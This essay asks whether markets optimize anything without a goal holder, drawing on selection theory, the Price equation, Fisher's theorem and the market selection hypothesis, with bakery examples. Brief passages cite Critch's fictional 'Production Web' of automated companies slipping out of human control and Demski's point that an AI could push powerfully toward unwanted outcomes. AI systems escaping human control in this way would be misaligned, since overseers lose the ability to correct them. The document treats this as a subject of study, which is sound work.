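# Do Markets Optimize for Anything? Selection Without a Goal Holder in an Economy of AI Agents

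## What it means to optimize when nobody holds the goal

In a market, many buyers and sellers trade on terms each finds acceptable, and their trades produce large-scale results that nobody chose. In a city's bread market, a baker sets the price of one shop's loaves and a customer decides whether to pay it. Nobody sets the average price of bread or decides whether the city will have forty small bakeries or three large chains. Yet the average price tends to settle, and over the years one kind of bakery may crowd out another so steadily that a visitor could suspect a plan.

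A goal holder is any person, organization or machine that represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. The bread market has many goal holders, each pursuing a small outcome such as a profit or a cheap breakfast, but none of them represents the overall result and works toward it. Does the market optimize anything, and if so, what? Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up this old question because AI agents may come to do much of an economy's work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, selling or writing software, with little supervision. If competition among such agents pushes the world in some direction, it matters whether any goal holder is aiming for that result.

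### Selection and its three conditions

Biology has the best-understood example of change with a direction but no planner. Selection is change in a population because some variants survive, grow or multiply more than others. Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals must differ (variation), the differences must correlate with rates of survival and reproduction (differential success), and parents must pass something on to their offspring (inheritance). As long as all three hold, the population will change.

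Lewontin's wording of the last condition was a little too strong. It required offspring to inherit fitness itself, that is, their parents' success at reproducing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that inheriting the trait is enough. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and children take after their parents in height. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer brings any advantage by then.

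Lewontin's scheme is useful outside biology because it leaves so much open. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. In his simplest example, Spiegelman and colleagues had RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a tube that starts with equal numbers holds about 1,400 mutants for every ordinary molecule after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute and neither gained on the other, so the direction of change came from the surroundings. For firms, those surroundings are the prices, laws, customers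 and owners that determine which of them grow.

Fitness is the rate at which a variant grows or multiplies relative to its rivals. For a firm, it is growth in capital or market share. Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases shows why the rate matters. Every individual in a population splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, but after ten days one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32, because A multiplies by 2 each day and B by the square root of 2. The Price equation, a short identity from population genetics, gives the exact size of the change that such differences in fitness produce.

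Firms fit the scheme less neatly than bacteria, since their deaths are much easier to see than their births. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills more of one type than another and nobody reproduces. He thinks it is largely right to deny that this culling alone is evolution by natural selection, though it is part of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, which covers one part of Darwin's process, from a "capacious" sense, which covers the whole cycle. In markets, bankruptcy can thin out the existing kinds of firm, but building on what survives also requires something to spread from the survivors.

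Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in 1982 that this something is the routine, an established way of doing things inside an organization, such as how a bakery orders flour, prices yesterday's loaves or trains a new assistant. They compared routines to genes. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) develops the comparison, describing the firm as the carrier of a bundle of routines whose fate depends on the firm's interactions with its environment. Routines are copied indirectly, when people imitate someone's habitual behavior until it becomes their own habit. An assistant who leaves to open a second bakery therefore takes along the old shop's improvements and quirks, including any it picked up last year, whereas genes don't pass on acquired traits in this way. *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (Nelson and Winter, 2002) describes skills and routines as the product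 of both learning and selection, so a change across an industry may come from firms revising what they do, with no firm growing or failing.

AI agents bring inheritance closer to the biological kind. An operator can run the same model with the same instructions a thousand times and get nearly exact copies. Variation arises when someone edits the instructions, the tools or the model. If operators then run more copies of the agents that earn more, all three conditions for selection hold, even though no AI system has reproduced itself or had the goal of doing so. A lineage is a line of AI systems, firms or prompts connected by copying with variation.

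### Two ways to define optimization without a mind

Selection changes the makeup of a population. Whether that counts as optimization depends on the definition, and two definitions have shaped the discussion among AI researchers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the earlier one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome from worst to best. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that actually happened, and compare that number with the total:

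optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. Each halving of the target adds one bit, so an outcome among the best one in a million scores about 20 bits.

The formula needs a ranking of outcomes but doesn't supply one. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares the resulting string the best one, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to call something an optimizer only when doing so helps predict what it will do and no simpler description works as well. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" predicts its behavior just as well. Calling a system an optimizer becomes useful when people can disturb it in so many ways that they cannot predict its path, but can still predict the narrow region where it will end up.

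The measure is hard to apply to a bread market. The market's score depends on whether outcomes are ranked by how cheap bread is or by bakers' profits. The measure also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, compares outcomes with a default distribution, which is what one would expect if nobody acted or if everyone took some standard action. It is hard to say what bread prices would be if nobody in the bread trade acted. And as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected, the measure ignores the number of trials. A process that ruins a thousand bakeries before producing a good one scores the same as a baker who succeeds the first time.

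In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization by how a system behaves, without using a ranking. An optimizing system tends to move from a large set of starting states, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of end states, the target set, and it keeps moving toward the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. His opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.41421, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a similar change.

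Flint's definition excludes some systems. Nudging one ball on a busy billiard table can change where all the balls come to rest, so the table has no target set. A satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a drop placed outside does not go back in. A process that passes all three tests is an optimizing process, whether or not it contains a goal holder.

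### A ball, a thermostat, evolution and a price

A ball in a bowl easily passes this test for optimizing. Its target is the bottom, and its basin is the inside of the bowl. It rolls back after a push unless the push sends it over the rim.

A thermostat wired to a heater also passes. The target is a narrow band around the set temperature, and the basin includes every temperature from which the heater can bring the room back. The room will recover if a window is opened for a minute, but it may not if the window stays open all night in January. Unlike the bowl, the thermostat stores a representation of its target, which anyone can change by turning a dial. This makes it about the simplest goal holder there is.

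Biological evolution meets Flint's conditions well over short spans and in steady surroundings. In the RNA experiment, any starting mixture that contains the resistant mutant moves toward one made up almost entirely of mutants, and it does so again if someone pours in more of the ordinary kind. But the target is stable only because an experimenter holds the tube's contents steady. Outside the laboratory, climates shift and organisms alter the conditions under which they and their neighbors live, so the target may move before the population reaches it. For the whole history of life, nobody has a good way to name a small target set in advance.

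The price of bread resembles the RNA more than the ball. If incomes, costs and tastes stay fixed, the price tends toward the level at which people want to buy as much bread as bakers want to sell. If a baker floods the city with cheap loaves, shoppers buy more, other bakers cut back, and the price rises again once the glut has passed. This return can fail in some markets, where traders take a falling price as a sign of further falls and sell, pushing the price further from where it was. A bad harvest is a different problem because it changes the target itself, as bending the bowl would change where the ball settles.

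Flint thinks there is often no answer to the question of which part of a system does the optimizing, and compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree grows back after someone cuts off a branch, although no separate part of it directs the growth. A market price can likewise recover with no trader in charge of it.

### Whether the definition admits too much

Some readers will take the ball in the bowl as proof that the definition is wrong. If a ball settling in a bowl counts as optimization, calling a market an optimizing process seems to tell us very little.

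Flint accepts that the ball optimizes, but replies that optimization comes in degrees. A ball alone stops at a barrier, while a capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lifts it over. The system with the robot withstands many more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly, and a long series of cases lies between the two. The robot also brings a new weakness, since a tiny change to its memory can disable it or make it push the ball uphill. No such tiny change would redirect a ball in a valley. Flint calls the ease of switching a system to a new target its retargetability.

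In a reply to the essay, one critic objected that Flint's conditions describe what mathematicians already call an attractor, and that they also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different remedies from a dangerous AI system. The critic thinks the conditions leave out learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goals in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

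The criticism is fair as a point about AI systems, since something can pass Flint's test without being able to learn. But the definition's breadth is an advantage when asking whether markets optimize, because a definition that required an agent would settle the question in advance. A market meets the definition to a greater degree than a ball does. If the law caps the price of bread, some bakers will shrink the loaf or sell under the counter. The market gets around the cap because some of the people in it look for ways to do so.

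### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimization" covers two different things. His main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method of computer search that constructs a candidate, gets a score for it, and tries another. It can try any option, testing one does not spoil the others, and only the final answer counts. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once. Every turn affects which turns remain possible, and judging how well the missile steered requires imagining flights that never took place. Thermostats and plants are also examples of control, whereas natural selection, which applies a filter over and over, counts as selection in Demski's sense.

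Demski's "selection" is broader than the biologist's because it includes simulated annealing, which needs no population. Both senses roughly fit the growth and failure of firms, which resembles a search through ways of running, say, a bakery. The likeness is imperfect because trying one option can change the others, and people have to live with every attempt. A chain that expands for ten years and then collapses may have closed the small shops for good. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes searching the world itself from searching a model of it. A route planner searches a model of the roads, so it can reject bad routes without anyone driving them, while water flowing downhill searches the ground itself. Competition among firms also searches in the world, where failed attempts can end in real bankruptcies.

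Selection and control can also operate one inside the other. A chess program plays a game one move at a time, choosing each move by searching through thousands it will never make. Firms similarly plan within a competition that none of them planned. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a slow outer test, such as bankruptcy, that constrains a faster inner learner whose aims may be mistaken. Demski remained unsure about the distinction. Evolution is clearly selection by his account, yet it operates live, like a controller. He suggested that the two terms may be better for classifying ways of analyzing things than for classifying the things themselves.

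### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on what happens when the participants change places, which Flint's definition and Demski's distinction mostly leave open. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The people at the front choose the route and the rest follow. The group still arrives even though the people at the front change along the way. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

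Critch reasons that a robust process of this kind probably has a control loop, a mechanism that keeps it on course by reducing departures. Among the walkers, the loop is the straggler's effort to rejoin the group. He proposes that in an economy it is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses ground to them, whoever runs it and whichever jobs it automates first. Critch illustrates this with invented stories about a "Production Web" of automated companies that slips out of human control. The stories make the concept clear, but because they are fiction, they give no evidence of how strong the pressure is in real industries.

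The restaurant example is also an imperfect model of a market, because the walkers all want dinner. The group is robust because its members share that goal and each would act to put the group back on course. Rival bakeries have no shared goal, and each would be glad to see the others fall behind. A market has to get its robustness from rewards and losses, which may keep it on course more or less tightly than a common purpose would.

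Critch declines to call these processes agents because doing so "would introduce more confusion than it's worth". He says readers who insist on the term could apply it to any process that cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. He still advises against this, and warns against treating the processes as people. He wants researchers to look for control loops outside the usual categories of people, companies and AI systems. He says a description in terms of agents and one in terms of the process can both be true, just as a chemical and a biological description of a human body can both be true.

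### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion about what markets optimize comes from mixing up three claims: that a process can be described as if it maximized something, that its mechanisms tend to move it toward some outcome, and that it has a goal.

The as-if description is the easiest to apply, because any history maximizes some quantity, such as one that equals 1 if exactly that history occurs and 0 otherwise. An as-if claim becomes informative only when somebody names the quantity, the maximand, in advance and it then predicts new cases. Economists who hold that firms behave as if they maximized profit meet at least the first condition by naming profit.

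A causal tendency takes more to establish. Someone has to disturb the process, or find a past disturbance, and see whether the process returns to its course. A tendency can exist without any ranking of better and worse. Suppose variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. The population may settle into a steady cycle and return to it after a shock, but no score could rank each winner above the loser. A tendency may also lack an end point. Flint allows for this for a person working to get rich, where the bank balance has no upper limit and the system follows a gradient upward.

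A system has a goal only if it represents an outcome and acts on that representation. Flint's retargetability offers a test, which is whether editing the representation redirects the system. Turning a thermostat's dial makes it heat the room to a different temperature, and editing the robot's memory makes it carry the ball elsewhere. A market has no stored aim for a legislator to edit. A tax on sugar changes what bakeries sell by changing what is profitable.

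A goal holder can foresee interference and prepare for it, while a process that only has a tendency deals with each obstacle when it arrives, except where goal holders inside it look ahead, as a bakers' association does when it lobbies against the tax. A process without a goal can still be powerful and dangerous. Demski argues that an AI system working like a thermostat or a plant, with no internal search and no plan to deceive anyone, could still push powerfully toward an outcome that nobody wants.

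## What selection increases and what it does not

If a market maximizes anything, the obvious candidate is growth. If fast-growing firms keep taking market share from slow-growing ones, average growth should rise until the fastest type has the whole market. Biologists have argued for decades over whether the same inference holds for organisms. Their mathematics and many of their objections apply to firms almost unchanged.

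### The Price equation

Suppose a market contains several types of firm. Type i starts the year with a share sᵢ of all sales, and its sales grow by a factor wᵢ, so that 1.10 means 10% growth. The average growth factor, w̄ = Σ sᵢwᵢ, is the growth of the whole market. At the end of the year type i has the share

sᵢ′ = sᵢwᵢ / w̄

Mathematicians call repeating this step replicator dynamics. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) use it to describe market shares in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*. A type gains share only if it grows faster than the market as a whole. The ratio wᵢ / w̄ is the type's relative fitness. Relative fitness always averages 1, so when biologists ask whether mean fitness rises, they mean the absolute average, w̄.

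Now take any trait that someone can measure, such as the price of a loaf, and call its value zᵢ for type i. The market average z̄ can change because shares shift between types or because firms within a type change what they do. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, separates the two by simple algebra. The change in the average is Σ sᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ sᵢzᵢ, and adding and subtracting Σ sᵢ′zᵢ turns it into

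Δz̄ = Σ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)zᵢ + Σ sᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Putting in the rule for the new shares gives the form that George Price published in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how closely growth and the trait go together. To calculate it, one takes the difference between each type's growth and average growth, multiplies it by the difference between the type's trait and the average trait, and averages the products using the shares as weights. If firms with a higher z grow faster, the covariance is positive and selection raises the average trait. The E term is the average change in the trait within types, weighted by growth. It covers everything other than selection, including learning, imitation and new management in the case of firms. *The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) adds separate terms for entry and exit, since a newly founded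 firm has no predecessor in the earlier count.

Critics of the equation have compared it to Johan Cruyff's advice that a football team should score one goal more than its opponent, which is always true but doesn't help. Frank, who had earlier called the equation a mathematical tautology, replies that a good identity is useful because it separates things that people would otherwise confuse. But an identity holds in every market, including one that optimizes nothing, so it cannot show that a market optimizes anything. It also covers only a single step, so predicting the following year requires further assumptions about how growth will respond.

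### Three types of bakery

Suppose a city has three types of bakery. The fast-growing ones bake cheaply in smoky ovens, and the smoke harms the neighbors but costs the bakeries nothing.

| Type | Share at start | Growth factor | Share after a year | Smoke per thousand loaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.467 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.300 | 1.10 | 0.308 | 1 |
| Fast | 0.200 | 1.20 | 0.224 | 2 |

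Growth is itself a trait, so the Price equation applies to it. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, a measure of spread. If each type keeps the same growth factor, nothing changes within types and the equation shrinks to

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

This is a simple version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In the example, the variance is 0.0061. Dividing it by the average growth of 1.07 gives 0.0057, and average growth rises by that amount, from 1.070 to about 1.076. Since a variance is never negative, average growth cannot fall.

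Selection uses up the variance it depends on, which Andersen and Holm compare to burning fuel. After 30 years the fast type holds 89% of the market and the variance is down to a fifth of its starting value. Average growth stops rising at 1.20, the growth of the best type in the city at the start. Selection alone will never produce a bakery with a growth of 1.30, because someone has to invent it first.

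Average smoke also rises in the first year, from 0.70 to about 0.76 units per thousand loaves, although no customer pays for smoke and no owner wants it. Total smoke rises more, by 16%, because the city also bakes more bread. Smoke is a correlated trait, one that changes under selection only because it is linked to another trait that the market rewards, in this case low cost. The Price equation includes the covariance between smoke and growth but not its cause, so the covariance would be exactly the same if customers liked the smell of smoke and paid for it.

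Small changes inside firms can offset this. If the two smoky types each cut their smoke by 0.1 units during the year, the within-type term is −0.053, and average smoke ends at 0.704, almost where it began.

Selection can also act on a trait without changing its average. If bakeries with tiny ovens and bakeries with huge ovens both fail, average oven size may stay the same while the variation in size shrinks. Andersen and Holm measure this by applying the Price equation to the variance of a trait. They call selection against the extremes stabilizing, and selection that increases the spread diversifying.

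### How the fittest can lower average fitness

Fisher's formula held in the bakery example because each type's growth didn't depend on what its rivals did, but often it does. Biologists call a variant's fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common the variants are.

Suppose a share d of firms is "dirty" and their pollution hurts everyone in the market equally, perhaps by driving customers out of the city. Each year, clean firms grow by a factor of 1.10 − 0.2d and dirty firms by 1.15 − 0.2d. The dirty firms' growth factor is always 0.05 higher, so they gain share every year until they have the whole market. But the average growth factor is 1.10 − 0.15d, which falls as they spread. A market that grew by 10% a year when every firm was clean shrinks by 5% a year once every firm is dirty.

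This is consistent with Fisher's theorem, as a one-year calculation shows. At d = 0.5, clean firms have a growth factor of 1.00 and dirty firms 1.05. The dirty share rises from 0.500 to 0.512, which alone would raise average growth by 0.0006, equal to the variance in growth divided by its mean. But the additional pollution lowers every firm's growth by 0.0024, so average growth falls by 0.0018.

This market passes Flint's test for an optimizing process. It moves to the all-dirty state from any starting point with some dirty firms, and it returns there if somebody cleans up a few of them. Yet average growth is lowest in that state.

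*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) shows that, in continuous time, mean fitness changes at a rate equal to the variance in fitness plus the average rate at which the types' own fitnesses are changing. The second term is zero only in special cases, such as when fitnesses are constant. Baez also proves a result that holds even when fitnesses change, in which the variance equals the square of the speed at which the population's makeup is changing, on a suitable measure of distance. Differences in growth therefore guarantee that a market's makeup will change, but not that its average growth will improve.

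Many biologists thought Fisher had proved that mean fitness always rises, and they dismissed his theorem when models appeared in which mean fitness fell. Frank (2026) recounts in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that in 1941 Fisher denied ever having written about the evolution of mean fitness and wondered why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept saying he had. In 1972 Price reinterpreted the theorem as describing only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would occur if each gene kept its average effect on fitness.

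Researchers still disagree about whether this partial change should be called "the effect of natural selection". Frank defends Fisher's approach as an early form of counterfactual reasoning, which isolates one cause by holding the others fixed. Economists do the same when they ask how much of a pay gap between two groups would remain if both had the same education. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, he points out that selection changes how common genes are, which often changes their average effects, so leaving out the second change omits part of what selection did. Birch's argument seems stronger in the market with dirty firms, because selection among firms is what spreads the pollution. The 0.0006 is a correct answer to a hypothetical question, but the change that the firms and their customers actually experience is −0.0018.

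### Copying errors and the survival of the flattest

Imperfect copying can also stop average growth from rising, even if every type's growth factor is fixed. In the example with three types of bakery, suppose a tenth of the business in the two faster types reverts to slow methods each year, perhaps because new staff never fully learn the faster ones. Average growth then falls from 1.070 to about 1.068, because this reversion lowers the average slightly more than selection raises it.

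Errors also change which type wins. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a biological model in which fitness forms a smooth peak over the possible designs and each offspring lands a small random distance from its parent. Some peaks are tall and narrow, so that a slight error ruins the design. Others are lower and broader. In the long run a lineage on a peak grows at the rate

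peak growth × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(n/2)

where n is the number of features that can go wrong, and ν is the square of the typical error divided by the width of the peak. Take a single feature. A bakery method with a peak growth of 1.20, and a width only twice the typical error, has a long-run growth factor of about 0.94. A method with a peak of 1.10 and a width ten times the error manages about 1.05. The second method takes over the market even though the best bakeries using the first one grow faster than any of its own. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that bore it out.

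Selection here favors the growth of a whole line of descendants, including failed copies. That growth can still serve as the quantity being maximized as long as the fitness peaks stay where they are. Harris's own model concerns AI systems that design their successors. Changes in that model are large and one-way, and fitness need not rise without further assumptions.

### When several traits change together

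The smoky ovens were a simple case of a problem that breeders know well: selecting animals for one trait often brings along others that nobody wanted. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way of untangling such effects in 1983, and Holm and colleagues adapt it to firms. For each trait they estimate a selection gradient, β, which is the effect of that trait on relative growth when the other measured traits stay the same. With two traits, and no change inside firms, the average of trait 1 changes by

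Δz̄₁ = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

The β₁ term is the effect of direct selection on the trait. The β₂ term is the effect of selection on the other trait, which can be large enough to reverse the direction of change.

Holm and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated populations of 100 firms. Each firm had three traits, and its growth fell with trait 1 and rose with traits 2 and 3. When the traits were drawn independently, the average of trait 1 fell as expected, by 0.376 in a typical run. The researchers then gave traits 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.95. In one run, the average of trait 1 rose by 0.079 even though the trait held firms back, with a gradient of −0.513. The average of trait 2 rose by only 0.127, despite a gradient of 0.482.

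In that run, direct selection lowered trait 1 by 0.53, while the trait's link with trait 2 raised it by 0.50. A chance correlation with trait 3 raised it by another 0.11, which was enough to cause the reversal. So a strong link between two traits can nearly stop selection from changing either one, and the direction of any small remaining change may depend on chance.

This makes it risky to infer what a market rewards from what is spreading in it. Holm and colleagues give the example of an industry in which firms grow faster if they have low wage costs and also if they can adapt their workforce easily. Adapting a workforce costs money, because people who leave take knowledge with them and their replacements need training. The average of each trait might therefore stay the same, even though both traits matter a great deal to each firm. The method can also only separate the effects of traits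 that don't always occur together. In the city with three types of bakery, smoke and growth always rise together, so a statistician would need data from a cheap bakery with clean ovens to tell whether the market rewards smoke or cheapness.

### Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

Many biologists who study animal behavior assume that organisms act as if they were maximizing their fitness, and this has served them well. Most population geneticists doubt that the assumption is justified. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, thinks the two camps have been talking about different things. When mean fitness falls, a property of the population is not being maximized. A biologist who calls an eye well designed means that an individual with that eye leaves more offspring than it would with any other possible form of the eye.

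Grafen states that claim as an optimization program, a device from economics with a set of available options and a maximand that ranks them. The proofs connect this program to the Price equation through two conditions. A population has "no scope for selection" if no heritable score's average is changing. It has "no potential for selection" if no available alternative would spread after one individual adopted it. Both conditions hold if and only if every individual is already doing the best it can. Grafen admits that the simplest of these results are obvious but values them for showing which assumptions they depend on.

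Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defends the same view with a case much like that of the dirty firms. Selfish individuals do better than their neighbors, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off. Gardner argues that individual fitness correctly predicts the direction of this change, while population fitness predicts the wrong one. On this account, models in which average fitness falls refute only the old idea that adaptation works "for the good of the species". This is a fair defense of a method for predicting behavior, but it is less comforting about markets, where people usually want to know how the whole population will fare.

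When relatives interact, Gardner and Grafen replace personal fitness with inclusive fitness, which weights an individual's effects on others by their relatedness. A trait that lowers its bearer's fitness by C and raises a partner's by B can then spread if rB exceeds C, where the relatedness r measures how reliably the partner carries the same trait.

Birch accepts Grafen's mathematics but doubts that it shows what organisms will be like. One gene protects people from malaria if they carry a single copy and causes sickle-cell anemia if they carry two. In a population where everyone has exactly one copy, everyone is as well off as possible and both of Grafen's conditions are met, but random mating will give half of the next generation either no copy or two. Another problem is contests like rock-paper-scissors, where genes that raise fitness keep spreading, as Grafen's results require, but the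 population only cycles through the same states.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he accepts that selection can push a population uphill, but only under particular conditions and usually not by the steepest route. He therefore considers it misleading to liken natural selection to goal-directed choice. Grafen has since softened his position on the total change, though not on individuals. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen 2020) derives a formula for the total change that adds the effects of a worsening environment, crowding, stabilizing selection and mutation to Fisher's variance.

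Only some of these objections apply to an economy. The sickle-cell problem comes from sexual reproduction, which breaks up successful combinations of genes. Something similar happens when a firm copies one routine from a rival without the others that made it work. An operator who duplicates an entire AI agent avoids this problem. Frequency dependence is harder to avoid, because a firm's sales, wages and prices nearly always depend on what its competitors do.

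### The conditions for a maximand

Selection maximizes average growth when each type's growth rate is unaffected by shifts in the types' shares or by anything outside the market, and when types copy themselves without error. Even then, selection can only favor the best type already present.

Selection maximizes a different quantity under a weaker condition, which is that growth factors are constant apart from a loss all firms share equally. In the market with dirty firms, pollution lowers every firm's growth factor by the same 0.2d. Without that loss, the factors are a constant 1.10 for clean firms and 1.15 for dirty ones, and their average, 1.10 + 0.05d, rises every year. The market therefore maximizes growth before the shared damage. Selection among competitors does nothing to reduce a harm that falls equally on all of them, because the harm does not change the differences between their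 growth factors.

Selection also raises average growth in some frequency-dependent markets, where each type's growth depends on which types it meets. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) splits a table of the growth from each pairing into a symmetric part, in which both sides of a meeting get the same, and an antisymmetric part, in which one side gains what the other loses. If the table is wholly symmetric, average growth never falls. The antisymmetric part cancels out of the average but still changes the types' shares, so it can lead to lower average growth or make the shares cycle. The growth factor is 1.15 for a dirty firm among clean ones and 0.90 for a clean firm among dirty ones, so their table is far from symmetric. In pure rock-paper-scissors, the symmetric part is zero.

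Birch suggests giving up the search for a quantity that selection always maximizes and working backward from particular cases. If a trait is close to the best available, the special conditions probably held while it was evolving, and researchers can look for independent evidence that they did. For an industry, researchers would check whether the same kinds of firm stayed ahead for long enough, whatever their rivals did, and whether their successors copied what made them grow.

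## Whether competition leaves only profit-maximizing firms

Economists' own candidate for what a market maximizes is profit. Textbook theory treats each firm as if it knew its costs and its customers' demand and chose the output that earns the most. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businesspeople actually set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces how the long dispute that followed led to a new defense of the theory, known as the market selection hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, competition removes firms or investors that do not maximize returns. The survivors then behave as if they maximize returns, so it may not matter how managers think.

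Armen Alchian published a version of the argument in 1950, Stephen Enke in 1951 and Milton Friedman in 1953. Alchian had first made it while teaching a class about the dispute. Enke, a colleague, said it would make an article, and Alchian scoffed that it was too obvious to publish. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Firms differ in how they do business.
2. Profitable firms grow, and firms that lose money shrink or close.
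3. A firm's way of doing business persists as it grows, or other firms copy it.
4. Therefore, the surviving firms act as if they were maximizing profit.

The three premises are Lewontin's conditions for selection, applied to firms. They are enough to show that an industry will change, but not to establish the end point that the conclusion specifies. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, point out that economists usually also conclude that their standard model of a market full of profit maximizers will describe the long run. But a market might remove every firm that doesn't maximize profit and still not behave like that model.

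### The best method tried and the best method possible

Alchian begins *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* by denying that "maximize profit" is a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because every choice has a range of possible results. A baker might choose between a market stall with small, steady earnings and a café that could do very well or fail. The baker can prefer one range of results to the other, but neither range is the maximum. Alchian knew the problem from work at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. Levallois describes a study there in which Alchian tested the usual formulas for predicting the labor needed to build airplanes. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were off by 25% on average.

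Alchian argues that order can emerge even if nobody has any foresight. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned well. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic shifts there, although no traveler has changed course.

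Economists can use the same reasoning to predict the effects of a wage increase even if every employer reports leaving its workforce unchanged. Firms that already use little labor gain a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine. In the Price equation, all of this change comes from the covariance term and none from changes within firms.

Alchian argued that firms need "positive profits" to survive, not maximum profits, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. The market therefore adopts whatever is relatively profitable among the methods that firms have actually tried. Friedman went further, arguing that a firm will prosper when it happens to act as if it were rationally maximizing returns with good information, and will otherwise tend to lose resources, whether its decisions are driven by habit, chance or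 anything else. He concluded that economists may assume that firms maximize returns. Enke likewise thought that economists could predict the overall result as if every firm knew how to secure the highest long-run profit.

Friedman's claim follows from Alchian's only if some firm tries the best possible method and conditions stay stable long enough for it to win. If no firm tries that method, selection can only spread the best one already in use, as with the three types of bakery. Alchian thought an economist who expects firms to reach the optimum "may be pushing his luck too far".

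Historians of the argument disagree about how far apart the two men were. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) calls Alchian's version much milder, because it implies only relatively superior results. Levallois reads Alchian as trusting that, given enough time, an industry will consist of maximizing firms. Some of Alchian's passages suggest this, such as one about survival conditions pushing firms toward an "unknowable optimum". But Alchian explicitly warns against expecting a maximum, which makes the milder reading more convincing.

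Luck further weakens the inference from survival to skill. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen will still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore poor evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started out.

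### Whether successful behavior is passed on

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked the biological analogy in 1952. According to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she objected that the analogy omits human purpose, although the search for profit is a main cause of what firms do. She also objected that it gives the growth of big companies an "aura of naturalness" that distracts from ethics and public policy. Penrose quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had likened the growth of a large business to producing a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

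Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the analogy, and that he had added it only because readers of a draft thought it would help. This answers the complaint about purpose reasonably well, because owners' plans are one more source of differences among firms, and selection can act on differences whatever their source. It is a weaker answer to another gap Penrose noticed, that Alchian never made clear what corresponds to genes in his theory. Levallois lists Sidney Winter and Geoffrey Hodgson among those who also considered this a serious weakness.

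Suppose a bakery sets its prices on a whim every January and one year happens to choose well. It makes a large profit and opens another shop. The next January it again sets prices on a whim, now in both shops. The bakery has grown, but good pricing has not spread, because the firm did not keep the behavior that made it grow.

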